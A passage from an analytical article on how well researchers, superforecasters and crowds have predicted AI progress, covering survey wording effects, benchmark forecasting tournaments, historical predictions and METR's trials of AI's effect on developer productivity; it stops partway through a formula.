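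If his explanation is right, the 2016 result was partly luck. That would fit with the other results, since there is only weak evidence that those researchers could predict which tasks AI would do first. The 2022 predictions were even worse in this respect, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order. He counts nine of the 2022 forecasts as too late, but ChatGPT accounts for five of them, and anyone who didn't foresee it was bound to miss all five.

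### The same question in different words

AI Impacts asks half of its respondents by what year a milestone will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. It asks the other half how likely the milestone is within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The two groups' answers differ widely, although someone with a settled opinion would answer both questions consistently. In 2023, the group asked for years gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of being feasible within 17 years, while the answers of the group asked for probabilities implied 34 years.

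The published date of 2047 combines answers to two wordings of the question, which on their own give about 2040 and 2057. That gap of about 17 years is larger than the 13-year shift between surveys that made news in 2023. The shift was still real, because both surveys used the same mixture of wordings and it also appeared among respondents who named years.

The effect was just as clear in the 2016 survey. When asked for the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving, the median researcher gave a date 40 years away, but when asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years, the median answer was 30%. Researchers gave AI a 50% chance of writing a song good enough for the American top forty within ten years when asked for a date, but a 27.5% chance when asked about ten years directly. Levermore compared the two wordings on ten of the narrow tasks. Asking for the chance within a fixed number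 of years produced later forecasts for five tasks, earlier forecasts for two and no difference for three.

This weakens his favourable result. He scored only the answers from researchers who named years, because the shortest fixed period didn't end until 2026, and those answers tend to be earlier. If the other half had also given probabilities for 2022, they might well have looked too pessimistic about the same tasks. Whether AI researchers underestimated progress may therefore depend on which half one scores.

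Asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the forecasts even more. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or very nearly. Yet in every survey, researchers have put full automation of labour between 56 and 104 years after HLMI. Grace and colleagues don't know why. The HLMI question asks respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the labour question doesn't. The labour question also comes after questions about particular jobs, including one that asks respondents to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought of such a job will probably give a late date for automating all jobs.

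At least one of these dates must be badly wrong, unless respondents understand the two questions as describing different events. The inconsistency is good evidence that many researchers have no settled forecast, but it doesn't show whether their forecasts are too late. People can cite the same survey to support short timelines (2042) or long ones (2098).

The most extreme example of question format affecting answers concerns risk instead of pace. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the probability of human extinction in two formats. One group first read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 750,000 times lower than the other group's, the difference between 5% and 1 in 15 million.

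AI Impacts doubts that this discredits its own figures on extinction, for which the median has been at least 5%. A researcher who believed the chance was one in a million but felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. AI Impacts adds that the effect has appeared only once. Forecasts of dates leave much less room for it, since few people would name a year hundreds of thousands of years away. But the forecast wait for HLMI halved among AI researchers themselves, simply because the question swapped the year and the probability.

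### Researchers on their own field

If experts dwell on the obstacles they know well, as Meikle suggested, researchers might think their own field is progressing more slowly, or is harder to automate, than it is. The economist Robin Hanson has informally asked AI researchers how far their subfield had come towards human-level ability in the past twenty years. Most said about 5% to 10% of the way, and hardly any had noticed progress speeding up. At a constant rate, the remaining progress would take another 180 to 380 years.

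In 2023, AI Impacts put a similar question to far more researchers and got a very different result. It asked them how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach that level in 19 years. In addition, 60% of respondents said their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it, and only 17% said the first half.

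Hanson's sample was small. He began asking in 2012, and his question only suited people with long careers, which mostly predated the recent advances. Many of the survey's respondents may have worked in the field only during years of fast progress. The difference may reflect when people entered the field more than any bias about it.

Researchers in the survey don't seem to rate their own areas as unusually slow. The 19-year projection is a little shorter than the 24 years they gave for HLMI when asked directly, as one would expect, because the slowest area determines when HLMI arrives. If each researcher believed their own area was the bottleneck, the projections from single areas should have been about as long as the HLMI forecast, or longer.

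The researchers' forecasts about their own jobs give more reason for suspicion. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on the 2016 survey, reports forecasts of a 50% chance that truck driving would be automated by 2027, retail sales by 2031 and surgery by 2053. Respondents expected the job of AI researcher to be automated later than all three, and even later than HLMI, although machines that do every task better than people would also do AI research better. In the 2023 survey, the date for AI researcher was earlier than in 2016, while the dates for the other three jobs were later. Respondents in 2023 also skipped the question about automating AI research more often than any other, though 90% of those who saw it answered.

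AI researchers may have put their own job last out of vanity, or because they believe that research of any kind is hard to automate. Their 2016 forecast for mathematics fits the second explanation. Most of them weren't mathematicians, yet they expected it to take 50 years for AI to prove theorems worthy of a leading mathematics journal. To find out whether AI researchers make a special exception for themselves, a survey would have to ask people in other jobs, such as surgeons and truck drivers, the same questions. If each group put its own job last, that would be an own-field bias. If the other groups also put AI research last, the researchers were only expressing a common opinion.

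The wording of the question again affects the forecast. In 2023, researchers gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could fine-tune a language model, a routine part of many AI researchers' work. Someone who considers such tasks one by one may expect AI to take over much of the job within years, yet still expect automating the whole job to take decades.

Researchers' forecasts also seem to depend on where they work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that automated AI research would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers see unpublished results, which may make them better informed, but they also have careers and often money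 invested in the technology's success. The interviews can't separate those influences, but they suggest that a survey with more company researchers would have produced earlier dates than the ones AI Impacts reports.

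## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Nobody can score most of the AI Impacts forecasts yet, and respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly. Organisers of forecasting tournaments ask about nearer events, score the answers and usually pay for accuracy. But few entrants are AI researchers. Many are superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts, usually on geopolitical questions. Others are domain experts, who may never have had their forecasts scored.

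### A mathematics test and a one-day margin

In August 2021, Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt's research group recruited forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate predictions. The forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks for the end of June in each of the next four years. The table shows the first year's results.

| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
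|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Mathematics contest problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising what happens in a video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Classifying images altered to cause mistakes | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The best MATH score was 6.9% when they made their forecasts. They expected it to almost double in a year, but it rose sevenfold. AI did slightly worse than they expected on the altered images.

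The developers of a model called Minerva raised the MATH record from about 7% to 50.3% and published the result on the day the forecasts fell due. If they had published a day later, the 12.7% forecast would have been too high. But a day's difference doesn't explain the errors in the forecasts for later years, which were also far too low. In 2021, the Hypermind forecasters expected 21% by June 2023 and 52% by June 2025. The score was 69.6% in June 2023 and 94.8% by the start of 2025, according to the Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?* (Barnett, 2021).

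Small prizes, about $20 per person for each question, may partly explain the forecasters' errors, as may Hypermind's software, which limited how much uncertainty they could express. Neither problem applied to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and an interest in AI, whom Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026. Even for that later date, they gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score of 50.3% or more.

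Forecasters could have allowed for a surprise of this kind. Few people had worked on MATH by mid-2021, so nobody knew what a determined attempt would achieve. On LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the paper that introduced it.

Steinhardt suspected that AI researchers would have done even worse. He was surprised that the Hypermind forecasters expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025, and he considered himself more optimistic about progress than most of his colleagues. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. But none of these researchers had written down a forecast, so he based his suspicion on his own reaction and on conversations.

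In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compared forecasts for June 2023 with the actual results, including his own forecasts from July 2022. He had expected slightly too much progress on MATH, where the result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and too little on MMLU, where it fell at the 66th. He concluded that experts can forecast reasonably well when they write down numbers and have some incentive to get them right, though his own results cover only one expert and two questions.

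The Hypermind forecasters badly underestimated MMLU progress again. In July 2022 their median forecast for the following June was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing models would already give 74.2%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that they underestimated progress by more than any other group Steinhardt compared. But the crowd on Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, overestimated progress on MATH. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* gives the crowd's median for June 2023 as 76.3%, almost seven points above the result. Some forecasters had evidently adjusted their expectations in response to Minerva, perhaps too much.

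Secrecy also made the forecasts worse. In a comment on Steinhardt's article, a participant says they skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did. When confidentiality keeps the best-informed people out of a contest, the forecasts can be too low even if everyone who enters has sound judgement.

### Errors in both directions on Metaculus

In 2019, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament on AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money for accurate forecasts. Its 111 questions covered outcomes between six months and more than six years away. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

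For each question, he found the percentile of the crowd's forecast at which the actual result fell. These percentiles would be spread about evenly if the crowd were unbiased and well calibrated, and would cluster near the top if it habitually expected too little progress. Over all 69 questions, he found no evidence of bias.

The crowd underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of new research papers. Its forecasts on economic questions, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, but that could have been chance. The errors cancelled out across categories, so a tournament with more benchmark questions might well have shown an overall bias.

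The benchmark questions are also the most relevant. Prieto doubts that some of the others measure AI progress. Several concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations, and the number of papers that appear in six months may depend on conference deadlines. Forecasters could overestimate those numbers and still underestimate AI progress.

Exponential growth bias should make forecasts less accurate at longer time horizons, but Prieto did not find this. The result is weak evidence against the bias, because he measured accuracy rather than the direction of the error, and the crowd was not very accurate at any horizon. About 30% of its forecasts scored worse than a forecast that treated every value in the permitted range as equally likely.

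Older Metaculus results don't show consistent underestimation either. An analysis of 64 AI questions in July 2021 found weak signs that the crowd expected faster progress than occurred. Another set of 34 questions, which top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts had answered in 2019 and 2020, showed no bias in either direction. Most of the forecasts in all these studies were due before or soon after ChatGPT's release, so they offer little evidence of how the crowd has done since.

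### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Another account reverses these numbers, but the difference is too small to affect the conclusions. More importantly, the experts came from all four fields, so only some of them specialised in AI.

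Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone could revise their answers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the process. They competed in teams for money, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains, and the organisers rewarded both accuracy and arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

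By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
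| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The institute calls these the probabilities of "the achieved outcomes". For the three test scores, that presumably means the probability of a score at least as high as the actual one, since any exact score is very unlikely.

Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000.

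The experts therefore expected more from technology in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Their better AI forecasts may be due as much to optimism about technology as to knowledge of AI. The climate results are also evidence against the idea that experts generally underestimate progress because they focus on obstacles.

Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical participant in either group did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't clearly beat the trend rule. FRI notes that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and both rules do well on such questions. Predicting no change would have been very inaccurate on MATH, however.

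Some of the superforecasters' early errors came from not knowing about recent results. Their initial 95th-percentile forecast for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, barely above Minerva's score from the summer of 2022. Steinhardt thinks the AI experts may have done better at that stage simply because they had heard about Minerva in time. The superforecasters later raised their forecasts, and one participant cited the Hypermind results as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

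The participants' forecasts of spending on AI were cautious too. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares them with Epoch AI's estimates of the cost of training the most expensive AI models. The superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6% to 11% a year and the experts by 6% to 20%, while Epoch's range was 34% to 91%. Growth of 11% a year roughly doubles spending over eight years, while even Epoch's lowest rate multiplies it by ten. About a third of the experts who answered were neither AI specialists nor experts on existential risk in general.

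On a related question about computing power in 2030, the experts began with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters. After the discussion, the experts lowered their forecasts by more than the superforecasters raised theirs. If Epoch's estimates are roughly right, the experts revised their forecasts in the wrong direction despite knowing more about the subject, perhaps because they deferred to colleagues with better forecasting records.

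### Four surprises or one

If the four AI results had been independent, the superforecasters' probability for all of them together would be

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

or about 3 in 100,000. The same calculation for the experts gives about 2 in 1,000. On those figures, it would be hard to blame the superforecasters' errors on bad luck.

But all four results came from language models, and *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* warns against treating questions on a single topic as independent. If every breakthrough that brought an Olympiad gold medal also brought the other three results, the probability of all four would equal that of the gold medal alone, which the superforecasters put at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%. It can't be higher than that, since all four can't happen without the gold medal.

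The superforecasters' probability for what happened could thus be anywhere from 3 in 100,000 to about 1 in 43, depending on how closely they thought the results were linked, which nobody asked them. Even 1 in 43 is a bad miss, but one miss in a single tournament doesn't establish a bias. The upper limit for the experts is about 1 in 12, which is not very remarkable.

The case for preferring the experts is also weaker because the results are linked. If the results were independent, the experts' probability for the combination would be about 65 times the superforecasters'. At the upper limits, it would be less than four times as high.

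The gold medal, which sets those limits, depended partly on luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains that systems from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. If one of the five had been harder, AI might not have won gold for another year. The 38 resolved questions also included other indicators of AI progress, so an average over these four may overstate the error in the AI forecasts.

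### Forecasters who expected fast progress

AI Digest surveyed 421 people, mostly readers of its newsletter and X posts, on what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, although four in five of those had five years or less. Half of all participants expected HLMI by 2030, far earlier than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did. If people tend to underestimate AI, this group should have been among the least affected.

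Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results. The second column shows the best score or latest figure that the organisers first gave participants.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
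| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, and too high on SWE-bench Verified and public concern. The FrontierMath forecast combined two opposite errors. In December 2024, partway through the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the benchmark. This raised the median forecast from around 30% below the eventual result to around 10% above it.

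Participants who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher forecasts for the next year's benchmark results than those who expected it later. The second group's forecasts were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Survey respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probability was 60% for a higher rating on cybersecurity, 65% on the ability to act autonomously, and 30% on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Treated as one person's forecasts, these medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, though three questions are too few to judge forecasting skill.

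Participants gave a low forecast for weapons partly because they thought AI was unlikely to devise a truly new threat. But OpenAI's rule would also raise the rating if a model could give meaningful help to someone with only basic training, and participants underestimated how soon that would happen. Epoch AI points out that superforecasters and biology experts also drastically underestimated such help in an earlier Forecasting Research Institute study of biological risk. The biologists knew their field, but they may have been unfamiliar with the latest AI models.

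AI Digest has since run a 2026 edition, which nobody can score in full before the year ends.

### The LEAP panel

In June 2025, FRI started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which will collect forecasts every month for three years. It began with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Fewer than half of the experts were computer scientists or worked in the AI industry. The others were economists and policy specialists, who made similar forecasts.

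In late 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports median expert forecasts of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for the end of 2030.

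The miss is less dramatic when counted in problems solved. A reader pointed out under the announcement that the section contained only 15 problems, so 33% means five. Each of the best four models had previously solved one, and together they had solved three different problems, two fewer than GPT-5.2.

Scores on small tests also depend partly on luck. A model that could solve 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty. Because the question concerned the best score by any model, every new release was another chance for a lucky result. Still, a forecaster who knew how small the test was should have accounted for this by giving high scores more probability. The panel's forecast for METR's time horizons also looked too low within weeks.

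LEAP's forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) will take much longer to check. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) defined AGI as a commercially available system that can do at least 90% of the desk work in every occupation better than nine in ten professionals, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

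News reports tend to omit that the experts' 2050 forecast assumes AGI will arrive by 2100. The experts gave an 80% chance of AGI by 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 and a 75% chance that it comes by 2065. The overall chance is therefore only 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and interpolating puts the 50% date at about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but the experts are plainly more cautious than "AGI by 2050" suggests.

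Experts who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026 slightly raised their ratings of how much AI would change society by 2040, from an average of 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale. The superforecasters started lower and moved further, from 7.50 to 7.89. This resembles the shift in the AI Impacts surveys, with the advantage that the same people answered both times.

Critics objected to another LEAP question, which offered three scenarios for the end of 2030 and called them slow, moderate and rapid progress. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. People who expected less than that had no scenario that matched their view. By calling so much progress "slow", the organisers may also have encouraged everyone to expect more.

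A co-author replied that participants had to choose the scenario that best matched reality, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Some people had told the team that AI could already do what the slow scenario described. The co-author also said that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers less careful. The reply addresses the complaint about the missing option but not the one about the labels.

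A second criticism led to a correction. FRI had reported that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but they had been asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. An expert might see a 40% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel will choose "rapid", and a 60% chance that nobody will. That expert could answer 40%, the average share, or 0%, the most likely share. FRI now reports that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". If the scenarios distorted the answers, they probably made the answers too high, so the scenarios can't explain why the coding forecast was too low.

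### The reasons forecasters gave

Scores measure how far forecasts missed, and forecasters' written explanations can help show why. Few people wrote explanations in the AI Digest survey. For revenue, for instance, Epoch AI had 33 explanations from 317 forecasters, and many were vague.

Some forecasters started from outdated numbers. The organisers first gave 55% as the record on SWE-bench Verified, then updated it to about 72% several weeks later. Some of the more cautious forecasters argued from the lower figure. The revenue question gave a starting value of $4.7 billion because its figure for OpenAI dated from August 2024. By the end of that year, the three companies' revenue rate was about $6.4 billion.

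The median revenue forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the starting value. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the old figure accounts for roughly two-fifths of the error. The rest arose because many forecasters extrapolated the past trend and assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees. Using an old number because nobody supplied a newer one is not a bias. The participant who withdrew from the MMLU question suspects that anchoring occurred on Hypermind, where the software displayed the current score next to the forecast. The AI Digest survey can't establish whether anchoring affects forecasts, because people who answered after o3 saw higher starting scores but had also learned that AI was better than they thought, which is a good reason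 to forecast higher scores. To separate the two effects, an organiser would have to show different starting scores to people who had heard the same news.

On Cybench, some forecasters wrote that the tasks were hard and gave a low number without looking at how fast scores had been rising. This isn't exponential growth bias, because they never considered a growth curve. On RE-Bench, the result was 1.13, and those who forecast between 0.9 and 1.2 were more likely to refer to past rates of improvement. Some forecasters ignored the maximum possible score of about 1.8 and predicted higher scores.

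Other low forecasts reflected expectations about companies rather than about AI. Many participants expected developers to avoid publishing high Cybench scores because a model that excels at hacking attracts scrutiny. A participant who correctly expected AI to reach 80%, but wrongly expected that no company would report it, might reasonably have forecast 62%.

The OSWorld forecasts come closer to showing a bias. Some forecasters expected slow progress because the tasks seemed to require looking at a screen, which language models did badly. But a program can do many of the tasks by typing commands, without seeing the screen. These forecasters had assumed that AI would have to use a computer the way people do, which is a small example of anthropocentric bias.

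Steinhardt published his reasons in advance and checked them a year later. For MATH, he had listed possible sources of improvement and estimated how much each would add. He forgot that newer models would be trained on more data as well as being larger. Any such list leaves out improvements that nobody has thought of, which should make forecasts too low. But he also overlooked that the next model to set the record might be trained on less mathematical text than Minerva, and the actual score was slightly below his median forecast.

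Most of these reasons came from newsletter readers and superforecasters, and people may write down a respectable-sounding reason for a number they guessed. LEAP has a larger collection from people with more expertise, with 1.7 million words of explanations from its first three rounds. As its questions resolve, researchers will be able to check whether experts who cite trends forecast better than those who cite obstacles.

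## Cases in which the pace of AI was overestimated

Forecasters in the tournaments underestimated many benchmark scores, but people have also overestimated the pace of AI since the field began. In 1950, Alan Turing expected that by 2000 a machine would fool 30% of questioners into taking it for a person. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, hoped to make a significant advance on problems such as language and abstraction in one summer. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39 years for one to beat the champion. In 1965, Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do.

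In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. Hinton may have been partly right about reading certain kinds of scan, but he was wrong about the profession, which also involves a good deal of other work.

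### Counting the early predictions

Famous mistakes are a poor sample of AI predictions, since people remember them because they were wrong. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) covers five well-known cases, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI, so not all famous predictions were optimistic.

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint if someone gave a range, the year by which they thought human-level AI was 50% likely if they gave probabilities, and the median prediction if the source reported several experts. Phrases such as "within thirty years" required a judgement call, since they could mean a range or a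 deadline.

The predicted dates for AI varied widely, often by fifty years, but 34 of the 95 fell between 16 and 25 years after the prediction. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. One theory is that someone who says "about twenty years" gets credit for working on something important, and nobody can prove them wrong during their current career. This fits the data better than the popular theory that researchers expect AI just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death.

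Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, but they have since given up this finding. Grace (2016) found in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that they had misread a column of their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the predictor was an expert, so Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups. Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by the predictor's occupation.

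| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI specialists | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Specialists in AGI commonly predict that AI is about twenty years away, but this tendency is much weaker among other AI researchers. Armstrong warns that the data are very sparse.

It would be a mistake to conclude from the 15 failures that researchers usually expect too much. Anyone who predicted human-level AI by 1985 was visibly wrong in 1986, but a prediction for 2075 can only turn out to be too late once the AI exists. Until then, every prediction that anyone can score will count as an overestimate. (The chess prediction escapes this problem, because a computer did eventually win.)

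The people who made public predictions may also have been unusually optimistic. In the 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people as are known to have published a date for human-level AI before 1980. Most of his respondents thought it would not arrive by 2014, and they were right. Armstrong and Sotala's database apparently counts the whole survey as one prediction.

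A habit of saying "twenty years" can also produce dates that are too late. If human-level AI arrives in 2035, someone who said twenty years in 1965 was fifty years too early, and someone who said it in 2020 was five years too late. Alexander suspected that respondents to the AI Impacts surveys had a similar habit, with a shorter wait, which made the later forecasts too pessimistic.

### Whether optimists choose the field

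AI Impacts argues that AI research attracts optimists, which would make researchers' forecasts too early even if they all reasoned well. Suppose well-informed people's estimates of the wait for human-level AI are spread evenly between 10 and 90 years, and only those who expect to wait less than 50 years become AI researchers. The median estimate is then 50 years for the whole group but 30 for the researchers. If the whole group's median is correct, the researchers' median is 20 years too early.

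AI Impacts treats the differences between groups' predictions as an upper limit on the effect of selection. The predictions differ by two decades between AGI specialists and other AI researchers, and by several more between AI researchers and everyone else. AI Impacts attributes most of the error to the specialists and researchers because they are the smaller, more selected groups. Since they also make most of the predictions, it expects published dates to be too early by on the order of decades.

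That is a large effect to infer from so little data. The predictions made since 2000 include 13 from AGI specialists, 16 from other AI researchers and only six from people who were neither researchers nor futurists. In Meikle's much larger sample, the public gave earlier dates than experts had, the opposite of what selection would produce, although the experts had answered several years earlier. Researchers have also made their own forecasts for HLMI much earlier since 2022. That may have been a mistake, but it would be surprising if they had already been decades too optimistic.

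### Developers who thought AI made them faster

Beliefs about current AI tools are easier to check than forecasts of human-level AI, which nobody can score yet. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on large software projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. They listed the tasks in advance and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for each task. When allowed AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

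The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, but AI increased it by 19%. Afterwards, they still believed AI had reduced it by 20%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, this means they expected to need 76 minutes with AI, needed 119 and thought they had needed 80.

Outside experts did worse. Economists predicted a saving of 39%, and machine-learning experts, some from leading AI companies, predicted 38%. They had read a detailed description of the trial and stood to earn up to $50 for an accurate answer. The incentive was weak, though, because someone who predicted 38% would still have received about $20.

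This is unusually direct evidence that AI specialists expected too much of AI. They overestimated what the tools could do at the time, not how fast the tools were improving, but a forecaster who overestimates current abilities will also expect later milestones too soon. The result applies to a narrow setting, since the developers knew their projects extremely well and fewer than half had used Cursor before. The estimate of the slowdown is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues examined 20 factors that might explain the slowdown and found evidence that five had contributed.

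METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that this time AI saved the original developers 18% of their time and the new ones 4%. The confidence intervals run from a 38% saving to a 9% loss for the original developers and from a 15% saving to a 9% loss for the new ones, so both include no effect.

METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people less willing to accept the restriction.

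*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers. It estimates a speedup of about 20%, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a large effect. Even so, this is only about half of what the machine-learning experts had predicted for older tools. The 18% saving is, however, close to what the original developers had wrongly believed a year earlier. If that figure is right, their belief became roughly true within about a year.

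People continue to report much larger gains than experiments find. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI had increased their speed and the value of their work. The two can differ because AI makes it easy to build things of little value, such as an interactive dashboard where a simple chart would do. The median worker reported working three times as fast and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Looking back to March 2025, when the first trial was finding a slowdown, they estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, and only about 2% of those METR emailed responded to the survey, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

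METR's staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. METR leans towards thinking this is because its staff knew about the trial and adjusted their answers towards the truth, but it acknowledges that they may have adjusted too far.

### More code, but few more finished products

Even when AI speeds up programming, the gain may not reach the people who use the software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits (saved changes) by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But MIT Sloan's summary puts the increase in finished releases at only 30%. Across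 four app marketplaces, the study found a moderate increase in new apps and no increase in total usage.

They explain the difference by the work that people still have to do, such as deciding what to build and checking the result. Their estimate of the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. In a standard model with that elasticity, where *A* is the work done with AI, *H* is the human work and both count equally,

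output = (½*A*^(−3) + ½*H*^(−3))^(−1/3)

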